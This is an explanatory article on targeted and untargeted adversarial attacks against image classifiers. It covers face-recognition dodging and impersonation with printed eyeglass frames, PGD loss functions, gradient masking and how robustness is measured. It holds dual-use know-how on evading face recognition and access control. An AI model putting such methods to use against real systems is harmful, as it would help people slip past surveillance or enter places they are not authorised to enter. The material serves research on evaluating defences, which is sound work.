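# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks, and what the difference means for defence

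## What an adversarial attack is and what it can aim for

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. In the standard example, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier then mislabels it. Researchers divide these attacks by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose in advance.

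Suppose a face recognition camera at an office door matches every face to a list of staff. Ana, who is on the list, may want the system to identify her as anyone but herself. Or she may want it to identify her as Carla, a colleague with access to the server room, in which case being identified as Ben would be a failure. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, called the first aim dodging and the second impersonation, and carried out both with printed spectacle frames. The two aims cause different harms, because dodging lets people evade surveillance, while impersonation lets them through doors they aren't authorised to open.

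### Classifiers and logits

A classifier takes an input x (here an image, represented as a list of pixel values) and returns one of k classes. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Often a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the prediction as the class with the highest probability, which is the same class because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

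Suppose a face-recognition system chooses among three people, and gives Ana's unaltered photograph logits of 5 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 1 for Carla, or probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. When Ana puts on a pair of patterned glasses, the logits change to 3.5, 3.8 and 1.4, and the system identifies her as Ben. She has dodged recognition, although her own logit is only 0.3 below Ben's. The glasses have barely helped her pass for Carla, because Carla's logit would have to overtake both Ana's and Ben's. In general, an untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class outscores the true one, while a targeted attack needs one particular class to outscore all k − 1 others.

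### The threat model

A claim that a classifier "resists attack" means little unless it specifies the attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence include a threat model, which states its assumptions about the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one the claim isn't falsifiable, because it is unclear which experimental results would contradict it.

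Capability covers what the attacker may change. Ana can alter the image the system receives, within a limit, but not the system's training data or weights. The limit is usually written D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x′ is the altered input, D is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget. Under one common distance, the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8. Other distances count the altered pixels (ℓ0) or measure the straight-line distance between the two images (ℓ2). The budget has to be small so that the altered photograph is still a photograph of Ana and any other answer is therefore wrong.

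Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly, but defend them as well-defined. They argue that a model that fails even under these budgets will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Someone who walks up to a camera can't control individual pixels, so Sharif and colleagues limited their attacker to the area of a pair of spectacle frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours inside it vary freely. For malware, the natural limit is that the altered program must still do its harmful work.

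Attackers vary in how much they know about the model. At one extreme, a white-box attacker has full access to its weights. At the other, a black-box attacker has no such access and may only be able to send in images and read the scores, or just the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against a white-box attacker who also knows how the defence works, because a model that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse isn't true.

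The remaining part of the threat model is the attacker's goal, which critics must respect as much as defenders. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack from outside the stated threat model may be useful research but does not break the defence. By that rule, if a defence claims only that nobody can pass for a chosen colleague, someone who merely goes unrecognised has not refuted it. The claim may still be a poor one to rely on if the system was meant to record who came into the building.

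### The two goals, formally

Let x be an input with true class y, and let f be the classifier. Within the budget D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

- an untargeted attack looks for an x′ with f(x′) ≠ y;
- a targeted attack looks for an x′ with f(x′) = t, where t is a class other than y that the attacker fixed beforehand, the target class.

*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) puts the two under one description. Every attack has a set of target labels, which contains a single label if the attack is targeted and all the incorrect labels if it is untargeted. (Sets of intermediate size are possible too, and have a section of their own later.)

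With two classes there is only one incorrect label, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. Carla's phone, for example, decides only between "Carla" and "not Carla". When Ana holds it up to her face, the only mistake it can make is to take her for Carla, so any error is an impersonation. When Carla holds it up, the only possible mistake is to reject her. With three or more classes, the goals differ. If the office list has three names, there are two wrong answers for Ana, and only one of them is Carla. With 2,622 names, the size of the largest system that Sharif and colleagues attacked, Carla would be one of 2,621 wrong answers.

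Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, because it makes the classifier wrong. The smallest change that produces some error is therefore never larger than the smallest change that produces a given error. If no change within the budget can make the classifier wrong, then no targeted attack within that budget can succeed. But a proof that the classifier cannot be made to label Ana as Carla does not rule out that it can be made to label her as Ben.

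All of that concerns which inputs exist within the budget. An attack has to search for them, and it can miss ones that exist. Carlini and colleagues point out that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute, so evaluators have to approximate it. Measured success rates therefore may not follow the order implied by the definitions, and a failed untargeted attack does not prove that a targeted one would fail too.

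Li and colleagues write the attacker's goal as f(x′) ≠ f(x), a change from the model's original answer, whereas the definition above uses the true class. The two definitions agree when the classifier gets the unaltered image right. If it gets that image wrong, the attacker has already succeeded under the true-class definition, and under the other definition could succeed by changing the model's answer to the correct one. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether they require x to be correctly classified before the attack.

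Someone who is not on a face-recognition system's staff list has no correct class to dodge, so she can only impersonate someone who is on it. Sharif and colleagues had to train two of their face-recognition models on their own faces because a model that had never seen them would always have misidentified them.

### Dodging and impersonation with printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to need smaller changes than impersonation, and their experiments allow a rough comparison. They had white-box access to three neural networks, which recognised 2,622 celebrities, 143 people and ten people respectively. They first attacked digital images, choosing impersonation targets at random. When the attacker could alter the whole face, which they tried only on the largest model, both kinds of attack succeeded every time. When the attacker could alter only the eyeglass frames, dodging still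 succeeded every time on all three models. Impersonation succeeded every time on the two smaller models and in 91.67% of attempts on the largest. They guess that with so many identities, many other people's classes lie between the attacker's and the target's, so the altered image has to cross several class boundaries.

Then three of the researchers printed the frames and wore them in front of a camera in a room without exterior windows. Each wearer had one randomly assigned target per model.

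| Wearer | People the model knew | Dodging | Assigned target | Impersonation | Impersonation, with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 | 97.22% | wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

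Dodging never fell below 80%. Impersonation went very well for four pairings and badly for two, and since each model had one of the bad pairings, the length of the list does not explain them. Some targets were just much harder for some faces. (Wearer B's target on the smaller model was one of her own co-authors, which is the office example almost exactly.)

The last column adds a threshold, as many real systems do, so that a name is reported only if its probability is high enough. Otherwise the system returns "no match". That is as good as a wrong name for someone who wants to go unrecognised, but it is a failure for an impersonator, and the two weak impersonations dropped to zero. A simple threshold therefore defends against impersonation but does not hinder someone who only wants to avoid recognition.

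Dodging was not always easy either. Wearer C's ordinary-sized frames did not fool the ten-person model in any image, and he reached 80% success only with larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him, since he was the only person in its training set who wore them. So the difficulty of an attack can depend on the class the attacker starts from as well as the one she aims for.

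The sample was small, with three wearers and six targets, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises against face recognition in real-life settings and concluded that digital perturbation attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live systems.

### Where the terms come from

Early work had little need to distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks, because it dealt mostly with classifiers that have two classes, such as spam filters. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find inputs that evade a classifier, but they were still sorting files into malicious and benign. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which was about targeted attacks on image classifiers. Because these classifiers had many classes, they had to choose which wrong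 label l they wanted. They then looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its valid range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy went the other way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step that makes the correct label less likely and leaves open which label replaces it. (How each goal becomes a loss function is the subject of the next section.)

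Papernot and colleagues then ranked four attack goals in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The mildest is to lower the model's confidence, which need not change its prediction. The second is to make the model predict any other class, which is the untargeted attack. The third, "targeted misclassification", is to produce some input, possibly meaningless noise, that the model assigns to a chosen class. The fourth, "source/target misclassification", is to start from a specific input and alter it so that the model assigns it to a chosen class. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), repeats the list and orders it by increasing complexity. Later usage blurred the distinction between the last two goals, and Carlini and colleagues treat "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for the same attack. What most papers now call a targeted attack is therefore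 the fourth goal, as when Ana passes for Carla.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that is inconsistent about whether evasion, its term for attacks on the inputs of a finished model, includes untargeted attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the two kinds of attack in a passage on white-box methods. An attack is targeted if the attacker selects the class of the adversarial example, and untargeted if the model assigns it to any other incorrect class. But the general definition of evasion mentions only samples whose classification can change to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". Read literally, that excludes untargeted attacks, including DeepFool, which the same chapter lists as an untargeted evasion attack. The glossary is broader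 and counts as an adversarial example any modified sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour, though it has no entry for targeted or untargeted attacks. This is probably loose drafting and not a considered position, but a reader who takes a definition of "evasion" from NIST should check which passage it came from.

The word "target" has three other common uses in this literature, which can cause confusion. One is "target model", which means the model under attack, so even an untargeted attack has a target model.

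"Targeted" also has an older sense, which concerns the input. In an early classification of attacks on learning systems from 2006, Barreno and colleagues called an attack targeted if it singles out a particular input or a small set of them, and indiscriminate if any of a broad class of inputs will do. Ana's dodging is targeted in this sense because it has to work for her face, but it is untargeted by the definitions above because she does not care whose name comes up.

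The term "targeted data poisoning" comes from the older sense of "targeted". In data poisoning, the attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues define the attack as targeted when it changes the model's prediction on a small number of selected samples, whether or not the attacker chooses the new prediction.

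## How an attacker's goal becomes a loss function and a distance

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can compute how each logit responds to a small change in each pixel. The predicted class stays the same under almost every tiny change and then jumps at a boundary, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere and can't guide a search. Attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the logits that replaces the yes-or-no test of success. This loss encodes the attacker's goal, so the rest of the procedure can stay the same when the goal changes.

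### The PGD loop

The most popular white-box procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a general test of robustness. It takes an image x, a budget ε and a smaller step size α. With an ℓ∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around x.
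2. Run the classifier on the current image x′ and compute the surrogate loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel would raise the loss.
4. Move every pixel by α, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.
5. Project the result back into the budget: return any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the limit, and keep every pixel in its valid range.
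6. Repeat from step 2 until the prediction meets the attacker's goal or the steps run out. Then, if there is computing time left, restart from another random point.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. Four upward steps bring it to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128.

The goal decides what happens in step 4. If L(x′, c) is the loss for class c and Π is the projection, the updates are

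- untargeted: x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))];
- targeted: x′ ← Π[x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, t))].

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct class y, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on the target class t. Only the label and the sign differ, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). They describe the untargeted version as "undoing training", since training lowers the loss on the correct class. The targeted version resembles training on a false label, except that it changes the image instead of the weights.

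To check how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher values. Their evidence covers only one loss function, cross-entropy on the correct class, and PGD with a different loss function can still find errors that this one misses.

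### Two losses, each in two forms

The cross-entropy loss for class c is −log p_c, where p_c is the softmax probability of c. This equals −z_c + log Σ_j e^{z_j}, where z_j is the logit of class j and the sum is over all classes. The margin loss compares logits without converting them to probabilities.

| | Untargeted attack raises | Targeted attack lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | −log p_t |
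| Margin | (highest logit other than z_y) − z_y | (highest logit other than z_t) − z_t |
| Margin at success | above 0 | below 0 |

Ana's unaltered photograph had logits of 5 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 1 for Carla. The untargeted margin was 3 − 5 = −2, and Ana dodges recognition when it rises above 0. To pass for Carla, she must bring the targeted margin, which was 5 − 1 = 4, below 0. With the patterned glasses on, the logits were 3.5, 3.8 and 1.4, so Ben was now Carla's strongest rival and the targeted margin was 3.8 − 1.4 = 2.4.

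Cross-entropy has no threshold of this kind. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4, the model misclassifies the input when another class has 0.5, but classifies it correctly when six other classes have 0.1 each. The loss is the same in both cases, so the loop has to check the prediction itself.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven losses in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They minimised the size of the change plus a constant c times the loss, rather than fixing a budget, and tuned c by binary search to get the smallest change that still produced the target class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a margin loss on the logits always succeeded for randomly chosen targets, with an average ℓ2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but needed an average change of 4.35. A margin loss on the probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases.

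The margin also does better in most later comparisons, though by varying amounts. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found the two losses about equally good on most models, with the margin slightly ahead on some. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran untargeted tests on 43 defended models using an improved PGD. The models still classified 54.00% of images correctly on average when the attack used cross-entropy, and 49.46% when it used the margin. Testing with cross-entropy alone would therefore have overestimated their robustness by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

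### Where the gradient vanishes

Part of the weakness of cross-entropy follows from its derivative. In −z_c + log Σ e^{z_j}, the first term contributes −1 to the derivative with respect to z_c and nothing to the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_i is e^{z_i} / Σ e^{z_j}, which is just p_i. So

- ∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1;
- ∂L/∂z_i = p_i for every other class i.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is (p_c − 1)∇z_c plus the sum of p_i∇z_i over the other classes. Since the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_c, every term goes to zero as p_c approaches 1.

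In an untargeted attack, c is the correct class, so the gradient is weakest at the start, when the model still gives that class a high probability. In a targeted attack, c is the target class, so the gradient is strong at the start and fades as the target's probability becomes high. For Ana's photograph, the untargeted attack pushes on the three logits with weights of −0.13, +0.12 and +0.02, while an attack aimed at Carla uses weights of −0.87, −0.12 and +0.98.

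A small gradient doesn't by itself stop an ℓ∞ attack, because the sign step discards the gradient's size. The attack does stop if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which can happen without the model being any more robust. For example, multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it drives the top probability towards 1, which can make the gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nearly every entry of the published model's gradient was zero, and PGD achieved little. When they divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, the same attack sharply reduced the measured robustness. This is a case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial inputs still exist.

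Carlini and Wagner had found the same flaw in defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation had inflated the logits, whose combined size averaged 482 on the distilled network and 5.8 on an ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner's margin attack, which works on the logits, succeeded on every image. The older targeted attack with cross-entropy failed, although its formula gives a strong gradient at the start. It probably failed because it computed the probabilities first, and the target's probability rounded to zero before the logarithm was taken.

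Their explanation of why cross-entropy did badly on ordinary networks is less convincing. They said its gradient is tiny around the original image, so c must start out enormous, which then makes later steps too greedy. That is true of another loss they tried, which uses the target's raw probability. The derivative of p_t with respect to z_t is p_t(1 − p_t), which is close to zero when p_t is. In cross-entropy, the logarithm cancels the factor p_t and leaves 1 − p_t, which is then close to 1.

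Papers on targeted attacks often treat vanishing gradients as a difficulty specific to those attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists them among the challenges that targeted attacks face on top of those they share with untargeted ones. The term here refers to the gradient shrinking near the end of the attack. This doesn't matter if the attacker only has to fool the model she is computing gradients on, because by then she has succeeded. It matters if she also wants the image to fool a second model, because a bigger lead for the target class on the first model tends to carry over better.

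In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked this lead over 50 attacked images. Under cross-entropy, it grew for a few iterations and then stalled, and further iterations only lowered all the leading logits together. With two classes, a lead of 6 gives the target a probability of 99.8%, so increasing the lead further barely reduces the loss.

One remedy, from *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), is to maximise the target's logit directly. The loss is then −z_t, whose derivative with respect to z_t is −1 however confident the model becomes. Zhao and colleagues also argue that earlier work stopped targeted attacks after too few iterations. Weng and colleagues got a similar effect by dividing the logits by a constant such as 5 or 20 inside the cross-entropy, the same trick that exposed the masked models above.

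### Why leaving a class is not the reverse of reaching one

Only a targeted attack moves towards a chosen class, although the two update rules look symmetrical. An untargeted attack just moves away from the correct class. On Ana's photograph, the untargeted attack gives Ben about seven times as much weight as Carla, only because Ben was already the runner-up. The search drifts towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even though it may not be able to reach that class.

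The asymmetry is exact for a linear classifier, where each logit changes at a constant rate as the pixels change. This makes the cross-entropy and the margin convex, or bowl-shaped, functions of the image. A targeted attack minimises its loss, so with suitable steps it reaches the lowest point within the budget from any starting image. An untargeted attack moves uphill instead, and where it ends up depends on where it starts. Neither attack has such a guarantee on a deep network, because the loss surface is more complicated.

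Gowal and colleagues show how an untargeted attack can fail, using a classifier with one input and three classes. Moving the input to the right raises the logit of class 1, but never enough to overtake the correct class within the budget, while moving it to the left lets class 2 overtake. An untargeted PGD attack with a random start moves to the right in half of its runs and ends at the edge of the budget with the input still correctly classified. With two random starts, the attack therefore succeeds 75% of the time. In a harsher version of the example, where fewer starting points lead to an error, two starts succeed only 25% of the time. An attack aimed at class 2 moves to the left from every starting point, so evaluators sometimes run one targeted attack per class even when any error counts as a success.

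### The nearest wrong region

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region of the target class t, while an untargeted attack can move it into any region except that of the correct class y. The smallest untargeted change therefore takes the image to the nearest wrong region, and its size equals that of the smallest targeted change over all choices of t.

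*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) treats an untargeted attack as one aimed at the easiest label, and concludes that a targeted attack is "strictly more challenging". "Strictly" is a slight overstatement, because the chosen target may be the easiest label.

A classifier with two inputs and three classes is enough to work through the distances. Let the logits be

- A = 2
- B = 1 + x1
- C = −1 + x1 + x2

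and let the attacker start from the point (0, 0), where A wins. Distances are straight-line (ℓ2) distances.

| Point | Distance from the start | A | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | A |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A and B tie |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 2 | 2 | all three tie |

B overtakes A when x1 exceeds 1, so the region of B begins at a distance of 1. C overtakes A when x1 + x2 exceeds 3, and the nearest point on that line is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. But B's logit there is 2.5, so the classifier predicts B. For the classifier to predict C, C must also overtake B, which requires x2 to exceed 2. The nearest point on the boundary of the region that meets both conditions is (1, 2), at a distance of √5 ≈ 2.24. Logits tie at these boundaries, so an attack must move slightly past them. With a budget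 of 1.5, an untargeted attack or an attack targeting B can succeed, but no attack can produce C.

The losses set off in matching directions. At the starting point, the gradient of the cross-entropy on A is about (0.29, 0.04), almost straight towards B. A targeted attack on C moves along (0.71, 0.96), which points up and to the right. (With an ℓ2 budget, PGD keeps the direction of the gradient and not just its signs.)

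The gap between 2.12 and 2.24 matters because some attacks described as targeted compare the target only with the correct class. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) defines its targeted boundary as the set of images where those two classes are tied, and one of Croce and Hein's losses is likewise designed only to raise z_t above z_y. In the example, such an attack could stop near (1.5, 1.5), where the model predicts B. An evaluator who counts any error would record a success, but Ana, trying to impersonate Carla, would be let in as Ben.

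B was both the runner-up and the nearest class, but the two need not coincide. Suppose a fourth class had the logit 4·x2. At the starting point it would score 0, behind B, and yet it would overtake A after a move of only 0.5. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove that for a linear classifier the nearest wrong class is the one with the smallest ratio of

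(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_y‖.

They call the numerator a distance to cover and the denominator the speed at which a change to the input covers it. The ratio is 1/1 for B and 2/4 for the extra class. A deep network is only approximately linear around an image, but the ratio still helps. Melamed and colleagues show two images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, where attacks aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes had failed. Attacks aimed at the classes ranked 18th and 52nd succeeded.

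DeepFool, the untargeted attack in NIST's list, applies the same geometry repeatedly. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats both steps from the new image until the prediction changes.

### How far apart easy and hard targets lie

Carlini and Wagner measured this spread by running only targeted attacks and choosing the target in three ways. For the average case, they attacked one wrong class chosen at random. For the best case, they attacked every wrong class and kept the one that needed the smallest change, which is an untargeted attack by the union argument. For the worst case, they kept the one that needed the largest change. On ImageNet, attacking all 999 wrong classes was too slow, so they drew 100 at random and took the best and worst of those.

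All their attacks succeeded every time, with these average changes on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1 (for ℓ0, the number of altered pixels):

| Data | Distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MNIST | ℓ0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
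| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | ℓ0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

These 2016 results are for undefended networks and are now of interest mainly for their pattern. How much harder the worst target is than the best depends heavily on the distance measure. On ImageNet, the worst target needed two and a half times as large a change as the best under ℓ∞, but more than a hundred times as many changed pixels under ℓ0. Even the worst target under ℓ∞ required shifting each pixel by less than 3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

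Misclassified images lower the best-case average for CIFAR-10. The model was right on only about 80% of unaltered images, and Carlini and Wagner note that a best-case attack on a misclassified image needs no change. On ImageNet they used only correctly classified images, but the sample of 100 classes will often have missed the true nearest class, so an untargeted attack could have succeeded with a smaller change.

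Harder targets reduced the success rate of weak attacks the most. On ImageNet, the single-step fast gradient sign method always caused some error, but it hit a random target only 2% of the time and never hit the hardest target. A version with many small steps hit the random target 99% of the time and the hardest target 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had tested only the single-step attack, the network would have looked almost immune to targeted attacks.

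Brendel and colleagues later measured median distances for both goals on six models. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, their ℓ2 attack needed a distance of 0.13 to cause any error and 0.40 to reach a given target. On a CIFAR-10 model hardened by training on attacked images, it needed 0.72 and 1.16. On a similarly hardened MNIST model, it needed 1.15 and 1.70, whereas Carlini and Wagner's older attack needed 3.24 and 4.79. Because reaching a given target is also an error, the true median minimum for any error on the MNIST model was at most 1.70, well below the older attack's 3.24.

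### Choosing a target

The choice of target classes affects a targeted attack's reported results as much as the attack method does. Random targets give an average over easy and hard classes. The runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit, takes little computation to find and is usually easy to reach, so it suits an evaluator who is looking for any error.

The opposite choice is to target the least likely class. Wiyatno and colleagues explain its appeal with ImageNet, which has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack may only make the model confuse these two similar-looking breeds, which is easy and fairly harmless. An attack that targets the least likely class makes the model label the dog as something like an aeroplane. However, the class with the lowest logit may not be the farthest away, for the same reason that the runner-up may not be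 the nearest. The least likely class is therefore a convenient approximation of the worst case, and finding the actual worst case requires an attack on every class. Carlini and Wagner mix the two in their ImageNet results, which are headed "least likely" although the text describes the hardest of 100 random targets.

Real attackers choose targets for reasons other than logit rank. Ana picked Carla because Carla has access to the server room, and Carla's logit may have any rank for Ana's face. An average over random colleagues can hide a pair for which impersonation is much easier, as the printed glasses showed. If the system has to keep people out of the server room, the tests should target the people who have access to it.

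## How success is counted, and why the counts are not interchangeable

Suppose the office system has a long staff list, and its testers alter photographs of 100 employees to try to make the system label each one as Carla. The system recognised all 100 before the changes, but now it labels 60 correctly, 10 as Carla and 30 as other colleagues. One tester could report that the system is still 60% accurate under attack, and another that the attack worked only 10% of the time. Both would be right, but neither figure measures how well the system would withstand attackers who will settle for any error.

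### Three measures and the order between them

Three percentages are in common use:

- **Robust accuracy** is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest untargeted attack tried.
- **Accuracy under targeted attack** is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack aimed at a chosen class.
- **Targeted success rate** is the share of attacked inputs to which it gives exactly the class the attacker chose.

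In the office test, accuracy under targeted attack is 60% and the targeted success rate is 10%. The two don't add up to 100% because the model put 30 photographs in classes that were neither correct nor the target. Nobody has measured robust accuracy yet, but it can't exceed 60%, since the model has already misclassified 40 photographs in this test.

The same reasoning gives a general order. Let R be the share of inputs for which no change within the budget causes any error, A the accuracy under some targeted attack within that budget, and T that attack's success rate. Then

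R ≤ A ≤ 1 − T.

The first inequality holds because an input that no allowed change can cause the model to misclassify stays correctly classified under any attack. The second holds because an input classified correctly is not classified as the target. Robustness to any error therefore implies robustness to every target at the same budget, but robustness to targeted attacks implies robustness to any error only if the tester has ruled out every wrong class for every input.

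Targeted attacks can have a low success rate against a useless classifier. For example, if a system answers "Ana" to every face, no attack can make it answer "Carla". This is one reason to report accuracy on unaltered inputs alongside the other figures, as Carlini and colleagues ask.

A test gives only an upper bound on R, the true value, so the measured figures can come out in the wrong order. This happened in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on single-step attacks and then ran two iterative attacks on it, with the same step size and number of steps. One attack was untargeted, and the other aimed at the class to which the model gave the lowest probability.

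| Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Accuracy after the untargeted attack | Accuracy after the least-likely-class attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 23.2% | 1.5% |

At the largest budget, the targeted attack caused errors on all but 1.5% of the images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 1.5%. The untargeted attack alone would have suggested 23.2%. The middle column also shows that the untargeted attack's success rate rose by only two percentage points when the budget quadrupled from 4 to 16, which suggests that the search had stalled. An untargeted search can stall for several reasons, and these figures don't show which one applied.

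Untargeted counts can also mislead because of what Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. A single-step untargeted attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and a model trained on such attacks can learn to infer the label from that change. Their model classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, so they advise against measuring robustness with single-step attacks that use the correct label. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, probably because their changes are less predictable.

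### A thousand classes with five in reach

Even with perfect attacks, targeted and untargeted measures can differ by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes labels every unaltered image correctly, and an attack can reach exactly five wrong classes for each image within the budget. A perfect untargeted attack succeeds on every image, so robust accuracy is 0%. A perfect targeted attack with a random target succeeds only when the target is one of the five reachable classes out of 999, which happens about 0.5% of the time. If the tester leaves the image unaltered whenever the target is out of reach, accuracy under targeted attack is about 99.5%.

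The share of images on which the tester finds an error rises slowly as the tester tries more targets. With ten different random targets per image, the tester finds an error on about 5% of the images. Finding an error on half of them takes about 130 targets per image, and guaranteeing one on every image takes 995.

Targeted success rates also depend on the number of classes. If an attack can reach five of the nine wrong classes in a ten-class classifier, it succeeds on a randomly chosen wrong class 56% of the time. Targeted success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are therefore not comparable, even if the attacks are equally good.

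The gap between the measures closes when an attack can reach nearly every class. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on undefended networks, for example, reached even the hardest targets every time. The choice of measure therefore matters most for a defence that partly works by putting some classes out of reach, and matters little for one that fails completely.

### The Adversarial Logit Pairing case

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence that adds a term to the training loss to penalise differences between the model's logits for an image and for an attacked version of it. Ordinary training on attacked images only trains the model to give both versions the same label, whereas pairing also trains it to treat them as nearly the same picture.

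On ImageNet, with white-box access and a perturbation budget of 16 (out of 255), the reported accuracy was 27.9% for training on attacked images with pairing, 3.9% for training on them without pairing, and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. With pairing, accuracy on unaltered images was 72%. All the attacks were targeted, aiming for either a random class or the least likely one, and took at most ten steps.

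The 1.5% is the last entry in the table above. Under the untargeted attack, the same older network kept 23.2%, so a reader who took the baseline from that column would have calculated a gain of under five points instead of 26. That would have been a bad comparison, but the reader could not have told that from the percentages alone.

Later the same year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Using the original evaluation code, they found that raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100 cut accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged.

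| Test, with a budget of 16 | Most steps | Still correct | Labelled as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, targeted | 10 | 27.9% | not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues, random targets | 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, untargeted | 1,000 | 0.1% | does not apply |

In the second row, 0.8% of the images ended in a class that was neither correct nor the target.

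Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image, so gradient descent needed more steps than on an undefended network. It still found adversarial examples, and at the full budget both networks had an accuracy of roughly zero.

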